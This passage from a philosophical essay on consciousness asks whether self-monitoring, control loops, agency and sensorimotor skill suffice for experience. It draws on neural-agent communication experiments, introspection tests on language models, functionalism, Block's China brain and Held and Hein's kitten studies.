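The programmers of the mirror robots decided what would count as "self". Wu and Xiao tested whether a system could learn this without help. They trained pairs of small neural networks, or agents, to play a ten-step game. Each agent has a secret state, one of three, which it sees only at the first step. At every step it must choose one action that fits its own state and another that fits its partner's. To do this, the agents have to remember their own states and communicate them to each other, using one of six signals or silence. Sending a signal carries a small penalty. The agents start with no language, and different pairs develop different codes. Once they could communicate, they chose correctly for their partner's state 91% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing.

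In the main version, each agent also receives an echo of its last message, but a random signal replaces it a quarter of the time. Across ten pairs, agents were about 12 percentage points more likely to speak after a corrupted echo than after a clean one. Their partners' rate of speaking hardly changed. The effect appeared in every pair, but its size varied widely. Three pairs often spoke again after a corrupted message, five did so a little under 10% of the time, and two almost never did.

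Unlike Wu and Xiao's thermometer, the agents can notice an error and adjust. The self-checking thermostat can too, so the contrast depends on Wu and Xiao's other condition, that the standard of correctness must come from within the system. A person chose the thermostat's 2 °C limit and designed the rule that applies it. An agent compares the echo with the message it was about to send, and it learned for itself which message to send in which state, from a reward that depended only on whether the two agents coordinated and how much they spoke.

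One might object that the agents have simply learned to use an extra input. Wu and Xiao tested this by changing what the input contained. They forced a mismatch in an agent's own message and measured how much more likely the agent was to speak at the next step:

| What the agent receives | Pairs | Change in its chance of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| An echo of its last message | 10 | +23.1 points |
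| No echo | 10 | about 0 |
| One of its own messages from a different game | 10 | about 0 |
| Its own and its partner's last messages, unlabelled and in random order | 5 | +23.5 points |

The agents learned to communicate about equally well in all four versions. In the last version, the agents weren't told which message was their own, yet changing a partner's message raised an agent's chance of speaking by only 7 points. So the agents had learned to tell their own messages from their partner's.

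They also responded more when a correction was useful. After a mismatch at step 1, the next message improved the partner's accuracy by 25 points compared with an unrelated message, and the sender was 36 points more likely to send a message. By step 3, the partner had usually identified the sender's state. A correction then improved accuracy by about 1 point, and the sender was less than 3 points more likely to send one. In another version, an agent's state sometimes changed during the game. After a mismatch, the agent nearly always sent the signal for its new state instead of repeating the old signal.

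These controls are more convincing than the measurement Wu and Xiao use to show that an agent retains an "intention". They could read the intended message from the agent's internal state with perfect accuracy, but could read the message actually sent only about 75% of the time. This is close to what one would expect however the agent worked, because the internal state produces the intended message in a single simple step, before any corruption happens.

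The origin of the standard may also matter less than Wu and Xiao suggest. The electronic controllers in most modern cars read back each bit as they send it over the car's wiring. If the wire carries a different bit when it shouldn't, they signal an error and resend the message. Engineers designed this rule, but what counts as correct depends on the message each controller is sending at the time. Suppose an engineer copied the numbers from a trained agent into a new network by hand. The copy would detect the same errors and respond in the same way, although it had learned nothing. If the agent monitors itself, so does the copy, which means a system can have this ability without acquiring it through learning.

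The experiment shows that a small network can learn to monitor its own messages and tell them from another's, with no module for a self and no word for "I". Wu and Xiao don't claim that the agents are conscious, and describe the result as a minimal version of one thing that higher-order theories require. The experiment is useful here mainly as a hard case, because anyone who thinks this kind of self-monitoring is enough for experience has to attribute experience to a network with 128 internal units that can send six signals, and anyone who disagrees has to say what more is needed.

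### Can a language model detect its own thoughts?

Large language models have far richer internal states, and they can answer questions about them. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, tested whether their answers depend on those states. A language model passes text through many layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers. Researchers can find the pattern that goes with a particular idea, for example by comparing the numbers for a text in capital letters with those for the same text in lower case. Lindsey added such patterns to a model's internal states and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The idea appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't have found it by reading.

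Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected the injection and named the idea about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. When he injected nothing, it almost never claimed to notice anything. In the successful trials, it reported something unusual before it had mentioned the idea, so it wasn't inferring the injection from its own earlier words. To check whether an injection just made the model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and he found no such effect.

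Another of Lindsey's tests resembles the one with corrupted echoes. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's internal states from before the word appeared, it more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The model seems to have been checking the word against an earlier internal state.

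Lindsey also tested whether models can deliberately change their internal states. He asked them to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The internal pattern representing aquariums was stronger than when he told them *not* to think about aquariums, although it was present in both cases. This shows that an instruction can alter a model's internal states without altering what it writes. But any change in the instructions changes those states in some way, and the test doesn't show that the model tracked whether it had succeeded.

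Later work supports the basic finding but suggests it is narrower. Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the injection test later in 2025 on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and it also named the idea 20% of the time. But its performance collapsed when they asked it to choose the idea from a list or reworded the question about whether there had been an injection. It was much better at judging how strong an injection was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that large open models could often detect that something had happened to their internal states but couldn't reliably tell what, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In some cases the models also seemed to infer an injection from how unusual the prompt seemed to them, rather than detect it more directly.

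Overall, these experiments are good evidence that some language models have a limited and unreliable ability to monitor themselves. When the experimenter changes the model's state, its report changes too, so the link between them is causal. Schubert's conversation with Gemini couldn't establish a causal link. But the blood-pressure reflex also detects and responds to an internal state, and nobody feels it working. The experiments therefore can't show whether having an injected thought, or noticing one, felt like anything to the model.

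Rosenthal might say that the model could have some kind of experience if it represents *itself* as having the thought. On Schubert's view, it would still have none without a detailed sensory field, though both views predict the same 20%.

The models' own words are also weak evidence of experience. They learned from text in which people describe noticing their thoughts, so they would produce similar descriptions whether or not they had experiences. Wu and Xiao avoided this problem by keeping human language out of their agents' training, but their agents therefore can't describe anything. Even a person can detect something without experiencing it in the usual way, as the blindsight patient DB did. Researchers took him seriously when he said it was nothing like seeing because they had no doubt that he knew what seeing was like, but they can't start from that assumption with a language model.

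## Is experience a step between input and output?

Many people think of the mind as a stage between the senses and the muscles. In *Perception, cognition, action*, Nanay gives the example of an apple: the sight of it sets off some process in your brain, which ends with you picking the apple up. On this view, experience belongs to the processing between input and action. A thermostat also takes in information and acts on it, so anyone who holds this view has to say which processing they mean.

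In *Consciousness defined*, McKenzie (2024) says consciousness is the apparatus that lets an agent make decisions. The apparatus needs perception to supply it with information, and memory, imagination, a sense of self and desires to use that information. It doesn't need to produce behaviour, because a dreamer makes decisions while lying almost still. McKenzie defends the list by imagining creatures that each lack one item. A creature without imagination could learn from the past but never picture a better future, so he classes it as unconscious. He suggests that it might be unable to suffer, but he makes an exception for physical pain, which seems to allow that the creature could feel pain. If it could feel pain, he has defined an ability to make decisions rather than experience.

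People also process a good deal that they can't report. Dennett's *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* describes an experiment that James Lackner and Merrill Garrett published in 1973. Listeners attended to an ambiguous sentence in one ear, such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack", while a different sentence played in the other. Some listeners heard "He extinguished the lantern" as the second sentence. They couldn't report it, but they favoured the meaning it suggested more than other listeners did. Perhaps they experienced the second sentence and forgot it at once. If they never experienced it, people can even work out what a sentence means without experiencing it.

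### Pain as a causal role

Functionalism is the most carefully developed version of the account. Hilary Putnam, David Armstrong and David Lewis worked it out in the 1960s and 1970s, and pain was their favourite example. Suppose you step on a drawing pin. The damage puts you in a state that makes you notice your foot, wince, pull the foot back and want the state to stop. Functionalists say that to be in pain is to be in a state with causes and effects like these.

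This looks circular, because wanting the pain to stop is itself a mental state. Lewis solved the problem with a technique from the mathematician Frank Ramsey. He took everything that common sense says about pain and its relations to other states, and replaced each mental word with a variable. A very short version would be *there are states x and y such that tissue damage causes x, x causes y, and x and y together cause withdrawal*. Pain is whatever fills the place of *x*, and the desire for it to stop is whatever fills the place of *y*. The only other terms in the sentence are "tissue damage" and "withdrawal", which aren't mental. A realistic version would have a variable for every kind of belief, desire and sensation, and would define them all together.

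Putnam identified pain with the functional state itself, so an octopus could be in pain although its nervous system is very different from ours. Armstrong and Lewis identified pain with whatever physical state plays the role, which might be one thing in people and another in octopuses. In 1980 Lewis imagined a Martian whose pain consists of small cavities in its feet filling with fluid, and a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. Lewis wanted both to count as being in pain. He said that the madman's state is pain because it plays the usual role in other people, which means that whether someone is in pain depends partly on what the same state does in others.

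The scheme of input, processing and output is too weak to define experience because it fits almost anything that responds to its surroundings. A simple thermostat needs only one internal state, which a cold room causes and which in turn causes heating. Functionalists require a network of states whose effects depend on one another. For example, a pin in your foot will normally make you cry out, but not if you are hiding from a burglar you believe is in the next room. The thermostat has no other states that could change how it reacts to the cold, which gives functionalists a principled reason to exclude it. But functionalism leaves open how much of the human network a creature needs before it can feel pain.

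### A nation that acts as one brain

In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), Ned Block argued that even the whole network is not enough. He imagined the government of China agreeing to run a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens has a two-way radio and follows one simple rule, such as pressing a button when a certain signal arrives while satellites overhead display a certain letter. The radios connect the citizens to one another and to an artificial body. If someone sticks a pin in the body's foot, the citizens relay signals that make the body pull its foot back and shout. Together, the citizens have the right pattern of causes and effects, so functionalism implies that something is in pain. The individual citizens are only pressing buttons, so the pain would have to belong to the nation as a whole, and Block found it very doubtful that the nation feels anything. If it doesn't,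 its state has the causal role of pain without the feeling, a possibility that philosophers call absent qualia.

Putnam had foreseen something like this. In 1967 he added the condition that nothing can feel pain if it has parts that each have the right sort of organization on their own, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single sufferer. Block replied with another story, in which tiny people build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles, and over several years these replace the particles in your body. You would then have parts that think for themselves, but it is hard to believe that you would stop feeling pain. Putnam's condition seems to be there only to exclude awkward cases.

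Dennett, though a functionalist himself, took this objection seriously. He asked what it was like to be the Ford administration, and answered that it was obviously not like anything, even if it was like something to be one of its members. He then tried to assemble a conscious subject from parts that are not conscious. In his model, perception and problem-solving send results to a short-term memory. A control unit queries this memory, may censor or interpret the answers, and can pass them to a speech unit. You are conscious of what reaches the memory, whether or not you talk about it. The unattended sentence about the lantern affected how listeners understood the other one without reaching this memory. The model explains why people can report some things and not others. But a government also has records, an executive and a press office, so someone who doubts that governments feel anything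 will have the same doubt about a system built on this model.

Functionalists reasonably reply that we find the idea of a nation feeling pain absurd partly because we picture its citizens one at a time. If you were small enough to walk around inside a brain, you would see cells passing signals but no pain. Leibniz made a similar point in 1714 about a machine the size of a mill. This reply weakens Block's intuition as evidence, but it doesn't show that the nation feels pain.

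Sydney Shoemaker went further in 1975 and argued that absent qualia are impossible. If a state without any feel could cause all the same beliefs that pain does, including the belief that one is in pain, then nobody could tell from introspection that their own pains had a feel. Since we can tell, he concluded, the feel must help cause the belief. Block answered in 1980 that the feel may cause the belief in us while something else causes it in the nation. In the same way, a spring drives a clockwork watch even though a quartz watch tells the time without one.

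David Chalmers supports the functionalists' verdict on the nation but rejects their theory of what experience is. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one by one with devices that do the same job. You go on behaving as before and saying that tomatoes look bright red. If your experience faded during the operation, you would at some stage be alert and rational yet completely wrong about how tomatoes looked to you. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and concludes that, as a law of nature, systems with the same organization have the same experience. Some people who go blind from brain damage do insist that they can see, but they usually show other signs of confusion. The argument makes it harder to draw a line between brains and nations. But it depends on trusting what people sincerely say about their own experience, which someone who believes in absent qualia already doubts.

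### Seeing, ducking and the nerves in between

Block's objection doesn't challenge the idea that perception comes first, then processing, then action. In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), Susan Hurley argued that this order is a mistake and called it the input-output picture. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, compares this view to a photographer carrying a camera to a better spot. The walk affects what will be in the photograph, but it ends before the shutter opens, and the quality of the photograph doesn't depend on how the camera got there.

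According to Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, the traditional view assumes that causation runs mainly from perception to action, and that perception and action are each only a means to the other. Behaviourists kept the first assumption and rejected the second. Ecological psychologists, who study how animals gather information by moving about, did the reverse. Hurley rejects both assumptions.

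Hurley also thinks the picture confuses two kinds of description. Times Higher Education's *Self emerges from the myths* (1999) gives the example of someone who sees a cricket ball flying towards them and ducks. Seeing and ducking are things the person does, while inputs and outputs are events in the person's nerves. She denies that the input is the same thing as the seeing, or that the output is the same thing as the ducking.

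Two of Hurley's cases, reviewed in *Hurley’s Transcendental Enactivism*, support this. When a person whose eye muscles are paralysed tries to look to one side, the image on the retina stays where it was, but the world seems to move. The input has not changed, so something about the output must have changed what the person sees. Ian Waterman lost the sense of where his limbs were, and learned to control them again by watching them. Hurley argues that his movements became intentional actions again once sight took over from bodily feeling. In her view, what people perceive and intend depends on loops that run from movement back to the senses. She calls these loops together a "dynamic singularity", which *Sensorimotor subjectivity* (2012) describes as a knot of looping processes centred on the organism.

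Critics reply that Hurley and Noë have mistaken causes of experience for parts of it, a charge that *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?* tries to answer. Seeing depends on blood reaching the brain, but blood flow isn't part of seeing, and movement may likewise affect seeing without being part of it. Hurley herself had warned against inferring that something is part of experience because experience depends on it, so her case doesn't rest on the loops alone.

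Hurley's main argument adapts one of Kant's. Your experiences belong to a single point of view. Kant said that a perception you couldn't think about would be nothing to you, so it couldn't be part of that point of view. Hurley agrees that you must be able to do something with a perception for it to be yours, but she thinks Kant's requirement would exclude many animals. She requires instead that you can use what you perceive in forming an intention, such as the intention to eat the cake *that is on the table*. Blindsight patients don't meet this requirement, since they use the visual information only when someone prompts them. If Hurley is right, only an agent could have a unified conscious perspective.

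Hurley also argues that self-awareness, in the sense of having thoughts about one's own experiences, can't unify those experiences merely by representing them as belonging together. Suppose you see something red and something pencil-shaped, and we want to know what makes both experiences yours. Adding a third state that represents the first two as belonging together doesn't help, because we would then have to ask what makes the third state yours. Hurley calls this the "just more content" problem.

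Hurley connects the loops with agency through a series of control circuits. The simplest works like a thermostat. The next predicts the results of its own output, so it doesn't have to wait for them. In more complex circuits, seeing an action can trigger a similar one. The system can then gain the ability to hold that response back, and later to simulate possible situations before acting. Perceptions and intentions appear gradually, as the same information becomes usable for different purposes. A chimpanzee called Sheba kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, even though the dish she chose went to another chimpanzee. When numerals replaced the sweets, she immediately chose the smaller number and received the larger share. In Hurley's terms, Sheba could use what she saw flexibly with numerals but not with sweets.

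The argument for agency depends on the claim that a creature that can do nothing with a perception does not consciously experience it. Block imagines an animal that has experiences but no rational control, and if such an animal is possible, the claim is false. Hurley would have to say either that the animal's pains belong to no perspective or that it has no pains. Even if we accept that the animal couldn't use its pain, it is harder to accept that the pain therefore wouldn't hurt.

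Functionalists can accept most of this. They define mental states by their causes and effects, and some of those effects can travel out through the muscles and back through the senses. Hurley criticizes the idea of a one-way sequence from input to output, not the idea that mental states have causal roles.

### Behaviour as the control of perception

William Powers, an engineer who began developing perceptual control theory in the 1950s, held that organisms vary their behaviour to keep their perceptions as they want them, reversing the usual view that perception serves to produce the right behaviour. John Dewey had made a similar point in 1896, writing that what we have is "a circuit, not an arc" (quoted in *AppraisalCloudPCT*).

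*Control blindness* uses a shower to explain the loop. The *perceptual signal* represents how warm the water is, and the *reference signal* specifies how warm it should be. The *error*, which is the reference minus the perception, drives the *output*, turning the hot-water handle. The output changes the water, which changes the perception. A *disturbance* is anything else that affects the water.

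Suppose that you want the water at 38 °C and it is at 38 °C. Someone then opens a tap in the kitchen, which makes your shower 8 °C colder. Every few seconds you turn the handle far enough to remove half of the remaining error:

| Step | Disturbance | Total change from the handle | Perceived temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 0 °C | 38 °C | 0 °C |
| 1 | −8 °C | 0 °C | 30 °C | 8 °C |
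| 2 | −8 °C | +4 °C | 34 °C | 4 °C |
| 3 | −8 °C | +6 °C | 36 °C | 2 °C |
| 4 | −8 °C | +7 °C | 37 °C | 1 °C |
| 5 | −8 °C | +7.5 °C | 37.5 °C | 0.5 °C |

By the last step, you have almost cancelled the disturbance by turning the handle, though you may not know that anyone has opened a tap. Someone who saw only your hand would learn more about the kitchen tap than about what you wanted. *Control blindness* reports three studies of this effect. People watched someone keep a knot in a pair of rubber bands in the right place while an experimenter pulled on the other end. Most of them didn't see what the person was trying to do and thought the hand was tracing a picture, such as two boxing kangaroos.

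The loop described so far is the same kind as a thermostat's. For Powers, living things differ because they set their own targets, whereas a person sets the target for an ordinary control device, as *To Mix or Not To Mix?* explains. Organisms also have loops arranged in levels, and the output of a higher loop is the target for a lower one. You want the water at 38 °C because you want to warm up, and on a hot day the same higher loop would set the target to 25 °C.

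"Perception" in this theory means a signal that represents some quantity, and nothing in the loop requires anyone to experience it. In 2022, the psychologist Warren Mansell tried to extend the theory to experience, using Powers's idea of *reorganization*. When important bodily variables, such as temperature, stay far from where they should be, the organism alters its own loops until the error falls. Suppose the shower's handle works backwards, so that turning it towards "hot" makes the water colder. Each correction then increases the error, so the control system itself has to change. According to Closer To Truth's *Mansell’s Perceptual Control Theory*, Mansell holds that phenomenal consciousness emerges from reorganization, and that exploring, attending and imagining then sustain it as access consciousness. In his account, self-awareness arises when people connect this information with symbols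 such as words.

This would explain why you notice the handle only when it stops working. But you also feel the warm water on mornings when the handle works and there is nothing to reorganize. Mansell could answer that some exploring is always going on, but he would still need to explain why changing one's own control loops should feel like something when running them doesn't. A learning program that adjusts itself when its errors persist seems to do the same thing, and the theory gives us no way to tell whether the program feels anything.

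### Separating one's own movements from the world's

When an animal moves, it changes what it senses. Its receptors respond the same way whatever the cause, so a shadow sliding across the eye could come from a predator or from the animal turning its head. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt called sensory change caused by the animal *reafference* and change caused by something outside it *exafference*. They proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each command to the muscles and compares it with the sensory input that follows.

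Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best evidence came from a hoverfly. If a striped drum turns around a fly, the fly reflexively turns with it. When the fly turns by itself, the stripes sweep across its eyes in the same way, yet it doesn't try to turn back. One explanation is that the fly's brain switches off the reflex whenever it moves. To test this, they twisted a fly's head through 180° and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which the stripes seemed to move. If the reflex had been off during movement, the fly would have walked normally. Instead it kept circling, as if each turn made it turn further. Its brain was evidently still using the visual signal, which now had the opposite sign from the one predicted from its movement command.

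The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) illustrates the principle with an eye that turns 10° to the right, so that the image shifts by −10°. Adding the copy of the command to the shift gives zero, and the world seems still. The same sum works for other cases:

| What happens | Copy of the command | Shift of the image | Sum | How things look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
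| You look 10° to the right | +10° | −10° | 0° | The apple stays still |
| You do so while the apple moves 4° to the right | +10° | −6° | +4° | The apple moves right |
| You press on your eye and turn it 2° to the right | 0° | −2° | −2° | The scene jumps left |
| You try to look 10° to the right with a paralysed eye | +10° | 0° | +10° | The scene jumps right |

The actual mechanism can't be that exact. If experimenters shift the whole scene while someone's eyes are moving, the person may miss a shift up to 30% as large as the eye movement, or 3° in this example. An object can also seem to jump against a background that stays still, although a single subtraction should affect the whole image equally. On a rival theory, the brain remembers where a few objects were, looks for them after the eye stops moving, and treats the world as stable if it finds them. On either theory, the animal has to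 distinguish changes caused by its own movements from other changes.

This may be one of the oldest jobs of a nervous system. *An option space for early neural evolution* (Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) contrasts models in which early nerves connected sensors to muscles with models in which they coordinated the parts of a growing body, and argues that we need both. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) proposes that much early sensing responded to the effects of the animal's own actions. An animal that swims feels the water flow past it, and one that bends feels its body change shape. By tracking such effects, an animal can sense and act as a single unit. The "self" in the title refers to this unity and involves no concept of a self. A sponge or a jellyfish could have some of what this requires.

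*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* goes further and proposes that an animal *feels* a touch only when it can mark the signal as caused by its own action or not. The smallest circuit that could do this has a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron between them. If this ability were enough for feeling, three cells could feel, and the small network argument would apply even more strongly than it does to five units. The proposal is more plausible as a claim about what feeling requires.

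There is good evidence that the distinction affects what people feel. In the late 1990s Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith had people move a lever with one hand, which made a robot stroke their other palm. The stroking felt less ticklish than when the robot moved by itself. When the experimenters delayed the robot by a fraction of a second, the stroking felt more ticklish again. Predicting the touch made it feel weaker, but people still felt it in every condition. The experiment doesn't show that someone who couldn't make such predictions would feel nothing.

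### Experience on the output side

Mandik (2010) argues in *Control Consciousness* that commands to the muscles contribute directly to experience. If experience belonged only to perception and the processing that follows it, these commands could affect experience only by changing what we sense. Mandik is interested in the experience of being in control, as when you flip a fried egg without breaking the yolk. You see the egg and feel the pan's weight, but you also seem to be *doing* something.

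Mandik argues against the alternative view that this experience consists only of feedback from skin, muscles and joints. His objection is that someone whose arm is numb can be aware of moving it without feeling it move. If the feedback view were right, that person would have no idea that they had moved or even tried to.

Jesse Prinz has a better sensory theory. Before you move, your brain predicts how the movement will feel, and Prinz regards this prediction as a sensory image. If the image matches what you then feel, you seem to be in control, and if it doesn't, something else seems to be moving you. Mandik accepts the prediction but denies that it has to be sensory, because it comes from a copy of a command and not from a sense organ. He adds that you can usually tell imagining an apple from seeing one, and much of the difference is that you can rotate or stretch the imagined apple at will.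 If an image is a sensory state that you produce deliberately, and the deliberateness is never part of the experience, imagining an apple should feel the same as seeing one.

Neither argument is decisive. In 1890, William James described a patient who had no feeling in his limbs. If someone secretly held a limb still while he tried to move it with his eyes shut, he believed it had moved. The patient's impression can't have come from feedback. But James thought all such impressions were sensory. He explained this one by the patient's *idea* of how the movement would feel, and Prinz could say the same. And images may differ from perceptions in how faint or unstable they are, as well as in how easily one can change them.

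Mandik also explains why many people find no experience of control when they look for it. Estimates of how much information the eye can carry range from about 1 million to 43 million bits a second, compared with about 10,000 for the ear and 10 to 12 for movement, so we should expect the experience of control to be thin and easy to miss. But the comparison isn't fair, because the figures for the eye and ear measure what the sense organs can transmit, while the figure for movement measures how quickly and accurately people can hit targets. Perception would also look thin if we measured it by how much people can report each second.

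People do a great deal on autopilot, so not every command is conscious. Mandik thinks a command is conscious only if it is at an intermediate level, between an abstract goal such as *grab the mug* and the detailed instructions to each muscle, and only when signals pass back and forth between levels. He says the same about perception. If he is right, experience can occur anywhere along the loop where processing has this form, not just on the input side. This would refute the view that all experience is sensory, but it wouldn't show that a creature needs conscious commands to see or feel pain.

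### From agency to experience

Control loops and reafference do help to explain agency. A falling rock changes its surroundings but isn't an agent. An animal is at least a simple agent if it holds something steady against disturbances, sets its own targets and keeps track of which changes it has caused. A passive device that maps each input to an output doesn't do these things, however much processing happens in between.

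A robot lawnmower can do versions of all of them. It keeps its battery above a certain level, and its next goal depends on how much charge is left. It can use the turning of its wheels to work out how much of the change in its camera image comes from its own movement. Engineers chose the rules that set its targets, but we didn't choose many of our own targets either, because they come from evolution. Hardly anyone thinks that the lawnmower feels anything. If they are right, agency this simple isn't enough for experience.

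Whether experience *requires* agency is a separate question. The first nervous systems tracked self-caused change, but that doesn't settle it, because a feature can outlast its original purpose. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Hurley does offer an argument, but its conclusion is about the ability to form intentions. Someone tied to a chair can still see the cake on the table and intend to eat it, even though they can't move any closer.

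## Must a conscious being be able to change what it perceives by acting?

Someone tied to a chair can still turn their head or close their eyes, and each of these movements changes what they see. Every animal that people confidently call conscious can do something similar. Perhaps conscious animals have this ability only because they wouldn't live long without it. The sensorimotor theory of perception makes the stronger claim that seeing consists in using this ability, so a creature with nothing like it couldn't see at all.

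### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, start by asking why signals from the eyes lead to seeing and signals from the ears lead to hearing, when both are the same kind of electrical signal. If the answer is that the signals go to different parts of the brain, we can still ask what makes one part produce sights and another produce sounds.

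O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a sea monster has mixed up the cables, so that the dials and screens no longer make sense. The engineers can press buttons and watch what changes to work out which signals come from which sensors. A brain could do the same, because each sense responds to movement in its own way. When you blink, the signals from your eyes change completely and those from your ears don't. When you walk towards a ringing phone, its image expands and its sound gets louder but stays at the same pitch. They call the rules governing these changes *sensorimotor contingencies*.

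Other rules depend on the object. A coin's image becomes an ellipse when you tilt the coin, and a jug's handle disappears from view when you turn the jug. On this theory, you see the coin as round when you explore it with a practical grasp of how its image would change. Few people could describe these changes, just as few could describe how they tie their shoelaces. Touch works the same way. When you hold a bottle, your fingers touch only part of it, but you feel that you are holding a whole bottle because you are ready for what you would feel if you slid your hand up to the neck.

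The theory explains well why seeing differs from hearing, since the two follow different rules. But the philosopher Daniel Hutto, in *Knowing What?*, objects that it relies heavily on practical knowledge without explaining what that is. O'Regan and Noë deny that seeing depends on a picture of the world inside the brain, but they also say that the brain has extracted the laws of sensorimotor contingency, which sounds like a different kind of internal representation. They could accept that it is one, because a stored rule about how images change is not a picture. But then it is less clear why brain activity can store the rule but can't produce the experience.

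O'Regan and Noë recognize that knowing the rules is also not enough for awareness. They give the example of a driver, like Armstrong's, who steers by the scene without noticing that the car ahead is red. He becomes aware of the colour when he uses it in thinking, planning or speech. So the full theory requires both a skill and the use of that skill in thought.

### Why you don't feel your blood pressure

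A theory about differences between sensations still has to explain why sensations feel like anything. O’Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, propose two marks that distinguish sensations from thoughts and from the body's silent regulation of itself. *Corporality* is the extent to which the activity in a nerve channel depends systematically on movements of the body. *Alerting capacity* is the extent to which a signal can seize your attention and interrupt what you are thinking about. Both are matters of degree, and researchers could measure both. O'Regan and colleagues apply them like this:

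| | Does moving change it? | Does it seize attention? | Sensory feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object in full view | A lot | Yes, if it changes suddenly | Full |
| A toothache | A little | Very strongly | Strong, but seems internal |
| The position of your limbs | A lot | No | None |
| An object you know is in another room | No | No | None |
| Nerves that monitor heartbeat and digestion | Very little | No | None |

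Blood pressure belongs in the last row, because the body adjusts it without interrupting your thoughts.

Standing up lowers the pressure at the sensors in your neck and running upstairs raises it, so the signals from those sensors depend on how you move. On this account, they lack a feel mainly because they lack the second mark, the ability to seize your attention. A toothache, by contrast, changes only moderately when you press on the tooth, yet it feels far more vivid than the position of your left foot, which you can change at will. If control over a sensation gave it its feel, the position of your foot should be the more vivid of the two.

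O'Regan and colleagues can reply that even a toothache changes a little when you chew. Their account also appeals to a sensation's power to seize your attention, but that power doesn't give you control over what you perceive. A signal that can interrupt your thinking must also reach whatever does the thinking, which is close to Dretske's explanation of why we don't feel the blood-pressure reflex. So one can accept the part of their account about attention without believing that a conscious being has to be able to act.

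Dreams weaken the requirement further. A dreamer lies still with almost no input from the senses, so moving can't change the dream in the usual way. O'Regan and colleagues answer that the dreamer implicitly supposes that moving would change the dream. In their view, the dreamer is in the state people are normally in when they could look around and find more detail, and that state is enough for experience. This is a reasonable way to deal with dreams, but it means that a conscious being needs only the expectation of control, which might be false, and this matters a great deal for people who are paralysed.

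### A self that uses the skill

O'Regan and colleagues say they are leaving self-awareness aside, but something like it appears in their account. They describe having a sensation as the perceiver "knowing that he is currently exercising" a skill, and add that a sensation is conscious when the person has access to it in Block's sense. In his 2011 book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, O'Regan explicitly required an agent with a self that has access to the fact that it is exercising the skill.

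O'Regan therefore requires both self-awareness and control over perception. On his view, a being that knew all about its own states but had never explored anything would have no sensory feel, and neither would a machine that explored skilfully but had no self with access to what it was doing. He treats the self as a matter of degree, so his theory might include dogs and babies. But he must then say how much of a self is enough, a problem that higher-order theorists also face with such cases.

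Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, thinks the two marks leave out too much of the self. He argues that experience also depends on the autonomy of a living body that maintains itself, and on a pre-reflective awareness of that body. If he is right, combining a sensor that moved with an alarm that interrupted would not make a perceiver, because the movements would not belong to anyone.

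### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on self-produced movement. They raised ten pairs of kittens with little or no normal visual experience, mostly in darkness, and then put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism transferred its movements to a small gondola carrying the other. Both kittens saw much the same thing, but only the first changed what it saw by walking.

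Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a long drop on the other. Each kitten climbed down from a central board 12 times. The active kittens chose the shallow side every time, while the passive ones chose each side about half the time.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a later experiment that made the comparison within a single animal. Each kitten walked with one eye uncovered and rode passively with the other uncovered. It then avoided the cliff when it could use the eye it had walked with, but failed to when it had to use the other. This makes it unlikely that passive kittens were just too timid or stiff to move properly.

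But the kittens may have been less interested in what they saw with the passive eye. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had the same amount of light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The kittens with the toy cars couldn't walk or steer, so walking doesn't seem to be necessary for learning to perceive depth. Bermejo and colleagues add that other researchers found the original result particularly hard to reproduce.

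Even if Held and Hein were right about learning, their experiment wouldn't show that the passive kittens had no visual experience. The kittens' pupils responded to light, and their eyes followed a moving hand. After two days of walking freely in a lighted room, they behaved normally on the visual cliff. The simplest explanation is that they could see but hadn't learned to use what they saw to guide their steps. They could also move their eyes while they rode, so they always had some control over what they saw.

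Held's experiments with people are more informative about experience, because people can say what they see. In one, participants marked the corners of a square while looking through a prism that shifted everything to one side. Between tests, they watched their own hand through the prism. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves learned to correct for the shift. In another experiment, people adapted to prisms if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also didn't adapt when they controlled the wheelchair themselves, even though their actions then changed what they saw.

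All these people saw the shifted world the whole time, whether or not they adapted to it. So if Held's results are right, moving in the right way helps people recalibrate a skill, but it isn't needed from moment to moment to have the experience. Several other groups found that people adapted equally well when someone else moved them, and some found adaptation with no movement at all.

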